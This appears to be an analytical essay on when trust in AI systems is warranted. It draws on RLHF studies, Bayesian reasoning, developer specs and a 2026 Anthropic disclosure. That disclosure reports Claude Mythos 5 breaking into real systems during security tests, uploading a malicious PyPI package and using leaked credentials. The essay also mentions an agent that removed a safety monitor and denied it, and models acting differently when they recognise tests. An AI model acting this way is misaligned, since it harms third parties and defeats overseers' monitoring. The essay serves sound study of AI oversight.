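If raters could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones, RLHF would reward convincing errors much less. Wen and colleagues tested the extreme case by training their models on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people much less than those trained on a reward that imitated human approval. On the programming task, evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated.

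The reading task went less well. The model learned to choose the right answer, but its reward did not depend on the argument it gave. Evaluators found its arguments unconvincing and often said they were unsure. The model deserved more trust than before, but people had little way to tell.

A developer could deal with this by rewarding a persuasive explanation only when the answer is right, and penalising it when the answer is wrong. For the shop owner's assistant, the company could use old tax returns that experts have already checked. The assistant would then lose points for convincing a rater to accept an unlawful deduction. It could still give a bad explanation for a correct entry, so the developer would have to check some of the reasons as well.

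Better checking would do less about sycophancy, because people sometimes approve of an answer even when they could have recognized its flaws. Using raters who have no stake in the answer would help. The Community Alignment results give some reason for optimism, since annotators comparing answers to mistaken moral claims slightly preferred the less agreeable ones. Approval training can therefore avoid producing unwarranted trust, but it is likely to produce it when raters cannot check the work or would rather not hear the result.

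The assistant's emails to suppliers have no answer key, but the company could at least delay rating them. A rater who reads an email on the day it goes out can judge little besides the tone. After a month, the rater can also see whether the supplier delivered the goods.

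## What evidence makes trust in an AI warranted

If a company can measure whether the assistant's emails get goods delivered, it could train the assistant to write emails that do, so it might wonder why it should aim at trust at all.

### A dilemma about measurement

If the company can use old tax returns with known answers and delayed ratings of the emails to measure the assistant's trustworthiness without asking whom people trust, it can train the assistant on those measurements directly. This training doesn't involve anyone's trust, so a target of warranted trust would be the same as a target of correct returns and useful emails.

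If the company has no such measurement, it can only find out how much customers or a panel of experts trust the assistant. Training on that raises perceived trustworthiness, and the model can learn to win approval for wrong answers. Warranted trust then seems to be either a redundant target or the same as being liked.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates similarly asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. If the acts are pious regardless of the gods' love, we can study piety without consulting the gods; otherwise, piety is whatever they happen to favour.

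A defender of the target can reply that warranted trust requires evidence people can use, as well as a trustworthy assistant. Suppose two companies sell the same bookkeeping model. One publishes its test results, lets outside accountants try to make the assistant fail, and logs the receipt behind each deduction. The other does none of this. The two products are equally aligned, but the shop owner can have warranted trust only in the first. An AI with good values that nobody can verify would therefore be aligned without meeting the target of warranted trust.

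A developer can train an assistant to behave well in ways people can check, such as keeping a clear log, but this only partly removes the need to target trust itself. Whether people can check something depends on who they are. A log of 2,000 lines is useful to an accountant and close to useless to the owner. The developer therefore has to study people too, and should measure how well they tell a good assistant from a bad one. It could do this by damaging some owners' copies and seeing who notices. Raising everyone's trust would not improve the result, because a charming manner makes the damaged version more popular as well.

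A developer can also measure how well people tell trustworthy assistants from untrustworthy ones. The dilemma includes only two options, measuring what the assistant is like and measuring how much people trust it.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a way to put a number on this. Write the owner's opinion as odds that the assistant is trustworthy in some matter. After she sees a piece of evidence E,

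new odds = old odds × P(E | trustworthy) / P(E | untrustworthy)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence supports trust only if a trustworthy assistant would produce it more often than an untrustworthy one. The table uses invented numbers to show three cases for an owner who starts out 50% confident that the assistant is trustworthy.

| Evidence | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
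|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frank, friendly manner | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Passes a test on old returns | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |
| Passes the same test, but can tell it is a test | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and the last row shows why this matters. The trustworthy assistant does no worse than before, and the owner sees the same pass. But the pass is now very little evidence that the assistant is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy one would probably have passed too.

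The row about manner covers most of the cues people use to judge one another. A person who hesitates, admits a doubt or tells the same story twice gives some evidence of honesty, because faking these things takes effort and liars slip up. A language model can produce these cues easily because it learned from an enormous amount of text by honest people. If raters like candour, training also rewards candid phrases whether or not the model is being honest. The more thoroughly a developer trains its models to seem trustworthy, the closer the likelihood ratio of these cues gets to 1. It could even fall below 1 if a model that bends the rules had learned to sound more open than one that follows them.

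Some of what a model writes about itself can still be useful. If somebody has checked that the assistant's entries marked "not sure" contain more errors than its other entries, the phrase is good evidence that an entry may be wrong. But then the owner depends on the check, and she has to ask who did it.

### How developers use the idea

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution discusses warranted trust in a passage about people becoming complacent and dependent on AI. The company wants Claude to help keep people's trust in line with how reliable AI is. It also wants people across the political spectrum to "rightly" see Claude as fair and trustworthy, which requires Claude to actually be so.

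Other parts of the document, if Claude followed them, would make tests of it much more informative. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing it, to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked, and not to hide from monitoring. But the company also generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and it grants that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate, whereas people can spot a broken rule fairly easily.

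The evidence matters most where Anthropic explains why Claude should not undermine human oversight. Its reasoning covers four cases:

| | The model accepts correction | The model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Good values** | A little value lost | Probably fine, but only by luck |
| **Bad values** | People can avert a disaster | Possibly a catastrophe |

Let p be the probability that the model's values are good, c the value lost when a good model defers to people, and D the damage that deference prevents when the values are bad. Asking the model to defer is worthwhile if

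(1 − p) × D > p × c

If D is 1,000 times c, this holds until p passes about 99.9%. The formula doesn't include the model's actual values, so a model with excellent values and one with terrible values get the same treatment if people have the same evidence about them. Only better evidence can change that. Anthropic accepts this, writing that it may impose restrictions it would regret "if we could better verify Claude's trustworthiness". It aims to extend Claude's autonomy as trust grows, based on direct checks, a track record or both.

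The case of a model with good but unverifiable values has practical relevance, since Anthropic, a leading developer, has written a policy for it. The arithmetic behind the policy seems right to me, but the policy gives a great deal of power to the people who judge the evidence, and Anthropic's official processes have the final say among the parties that instruct Claude.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, partly because people's ability to trust Claude will change. That is sensible, but every amendment makes Claude's record under the older text a slightly worse guide to its future behavior. (In late November 2026, the version on Anthropic's website had nearly the same preface as in January.) An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) described how hard it is to monitor and enforce states'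 compliance in areas such as national security, and cited reports that the US military had used Claude to select targets in the war in Iran. Ordinary users see almost no evidence of how a model behaves in those areas.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026, which the company announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, addresses trust through the model's conduct. It is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), transparency includes the model being truthful about its actions and uncertainty, and care includes doing work that people can rely on.

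*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section of the spec, which says the model should support oversight and shutdown, make its actions legible and flag any evidence that it is misaligned. Under another new rule, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless explicitly told otherwise. If a model followed that rule, its behaviour in tests would be better evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

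Mowshowitz welcomed the section on oversight but had several complaints. He thinks the rule should cover all effects, not only side effects. He also thinks many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Finally, he regrets that OpenAI merged two sources of risk, misaligned goals and execution errors, into "failures originating with GPT". This distinction matters for trust because an owner needs different evidence to find out whether her assistant can't apply a rule or won't.

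Neither document is evidence that a model behaves as its developer intends. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Such documents are what Jacovi and colleagues call contracts, and people still need a reason to think that the model will follow them.

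### Reasons and results

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from reasoning that a person can observe and that makes sense to her, while extrinsic trust comes from the AI's behaviour. The owner's trust is intrinsic if she reads the assistant's reason for deducting a laptop in its log and agrees with it. It is extrinsic if she trusts the deduction because the assistant got 300 old tax returns right.

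Intrinsic trust rests on the AI's own reasoning, so a user doesn't need anyone else's word. But she must be able to judge that reasoning, which is hard if she bought a tax assistant because she doesn't know much tax law. The reasons she reads must also be the ones that produced the assistant's figure, and a model can write a sound justification for a figure it reached in some other way.

With extrinsic trust, she is really trusting the evaluation. The 300 old returns are evidence only if they resemble hers, their official answers are correct, and the company didn't train the assistant on them. Somebody must have checked this, and she needs a reason to trust that person. Perhaps a trade magazine vouches for the tester, and she trusts the magazine because, as far as she knows, its past recommendations have worked out.

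Each step in this regress adds some doubt. If a chain has five links that fail independently, and each is 95% likely to be sound, the whole chain is about 77% likely to be sound. Standard documentation can make the links easier to inspect. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues matched the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI with existing kinds of documentation, such as "model cards" that report a model's performance, and with methods of analysis. They could list neither for "fallback plan and general safety". Developers now publish much longer safety documents, but a document's length doesn't show who checked its contents.

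### Evidence that changed its meaning

The regress became a practical matter for Anthropic in the summer of 2026. In its July 30 report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each model had a capture-the-flag task, which required it to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had made it available.

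Anthropic at first interpreted these incidents as mostly operational failures. In their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew that interpretation and added a fourth incident. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

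In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to plant malicious code in a software package that a user on the fictional network would install, and it uploaded the package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter the firm's live database.

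Anthropic's researchers then tested whether the talk of a simulation explained what the model did:

- They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so about 1% of the time.
- They replayed the moment just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. It now wrote that the target might be real 88% of the time instead of 11%, but it went on attacking about as often as before.
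- They asked it partway through whether it was causing real harm. It admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question came with an assurance that no operator would read the reply.
- They reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

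The model reliably avoided uploading the package by the original route only when it was told unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards answers that let it continue, and that it pursued its task recklessly. The researchers found no sign that it was deliberately dishonest, had goals of its own, or tried to hide what it had done.

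The July reading rested on intrinsic trust. People could see the model's reasoning, and it made sense because a model that thinks it is in a simulation has no reason to hold back. The experiments with altered evidence showed that the model's stated belief had little to do with its behaviour. These experiments resemble the test Jacovi and colleagues proposed for people's trust, except that the researchers changed the evidence and watched the model.

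A single good act proves little about an AI's character. In another of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its surroundings were real. When the researchers replayed the situation, the model carried on attacking in most of the runs.

How much trust should change depends on the contract. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything and further safeguards apply. The shop owner has little reason to doubt her assistant's arithmetic, but more reason to doubt its explanation of why a deduction was lawful, especially late in a long task, after it has committed itself to a low tax bill. Everyone has reason to put less weight on pre-release audits, because Anthropic's audits did not reveal misalignment this severe, although Anthropic had reported milder forms of both problems. Trust based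 on those audits would have been justified but not well-grounded.

### Where the regress can stop

A long record of good results seems the most natural basis for trust because it requires no theory of how the AI works. It is good evidence about common situations but poor evidence about rare ones. If an assistant goes badly wrong in one situation out of 10,000, someone who watches it handle 1,000 has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. They would have to watch about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company with millions of users can collect that many cases, but they come from a particular version of the model and are weaker evidence about it after an update.

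Someone also has to review the record. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. Another limitation is that Claude was reviewing transcripts from related models.

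Independent auditors help because their mistakes and interests differ from the developer's. Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so the prospect of an outside review had already improved the evidence. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information with it, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported a separate incident from its own tests. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so one partner's misconfiguration could not explain the whole problem.

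Auditors can be independent of the developer and still depend on the same evidence. Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If their errors are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If all three rely on the same transcripts, and the model's reasoning in those transcripts misleads them in the same way, the figure could be close to 20%. Automated monitors have this weakness too. Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as a simulation. Its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

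Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could provide evidence beyond the model's stated reasons and its results. Anthropic's researchers used one tool that translates a model's internal activity into paragraphs of ordinary language and another that scores how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. The results weakly suggested that Mythos 5 sometimes stated its view with more confidence than its internal state supported. However, the translations can contain made-up details, and the scores cover only single words. The researchers still put most trust in written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, the methods they know best, even though written reasoning had misled them in an earlier incident. For now, relying on interpretability means trusting its tools as well, and people need tests to find out when those tools are right.

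The remaining option is to rely on institutions. The owner doesn't check her human accountant's exam results, because a professional body has already done so and can take away his licence. She doesn't need to trust that body completely either, because journalists, courts and rival accountants would all gain by exposing its faults. In arrangements like this, people check one another, so the regress has no final checker. This works as long as enough of them would lose something by covering up a fault.

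AI developers have only part of this so far. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress "on faith", but the report is still the company's assessment of itself. The September disclosure is better evidence, partly because it was embarrassing. A careless company would have been less likely to publish it, so its likelihood ratio is high. Anthropic also released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can dispute its analysis. But if frank disclosures become a way to win praise, careless companies will learn to write them, and the ratio will fall.

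### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google, tries to specify what people should look for when deciding whether to trust an AI. It concerns AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant human input and change what people know. Such a system might run experiments, write news reports or decide what an archive keeps. No one can master every subject, so people already depend on the testimony of scientists and journalists. They may soon depend on AI agents that depend on other AI agents.

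Marchal and colleagues ask what an AI does and how reliably it does it, setting aside whether it really has beliefs. They propose that a trustworthy agent should have three properties that people can verify: demonstrable competence, falsifiability, and epistemically virtuous behaviour, meaning it behaves as a good inquirer would. Its goals should also fit human goals about knowledge. They also want technical systems around the agents that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience.

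Verification brings the regress back, because an agent demonstrates competence in a test and people then have to trust the test. Virtuous behaviour is even harder to verify. An agent that admits its limits and cites the other side may have good habits of inquiry, or it may have learned that raters like these things, and the two look the same on any single occasion. To tell them apart, someone would have to vary the circumstances, as Anthropic's researchers did, and check whether the agent still behaves this way when doing so gets in the way of finishing the task. Mythos 5 wrote many sentences weighing the evidence about its surroundings, but they did not change what it did.

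Falsifiability does more to warrant trust. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. If the assistant writes only "this deduction is lawful", the owner has to accept or reject the claim without a way to check it. If it also names the rule, the receipt and the limit it applied, any accountant can check the claim and refute it if it is wrong. This considerably shortens the chain of trust, because the owner doesn't have to trust one particular tester, only to expect that someone competent would object to an error.

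The framework still needs people with the skill and motive to check the evidence. Marchal and colleagues themselves warn that human review of AI agents' work could become obsolete as the agents take over more of it. If nobody tries to refute a claim, the fact that it could be refuted adds little support. The framework therefore moves the regress from whether an AI is trustworthy to whether enough people are still checking. This is an improvement because a society can fund more checking and count the people who do it.

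The owner can do some of this herself. Each month she could slip a receipt for a family dinner into the box and see whether the assistant deducts it as a business expense. If a careless assistant would deduct it half the time and a careful one never would, four months without a mistake give a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises her confidence that the assistant is careful from 50% to 94%. She can do this without a reviewer, auditor or published document, but it only works if the assistant can't tell which receipt is the test. She learns nothing from it about how the assistant handles foreign sales, or whether it is steering her towards the lender that pays commission.
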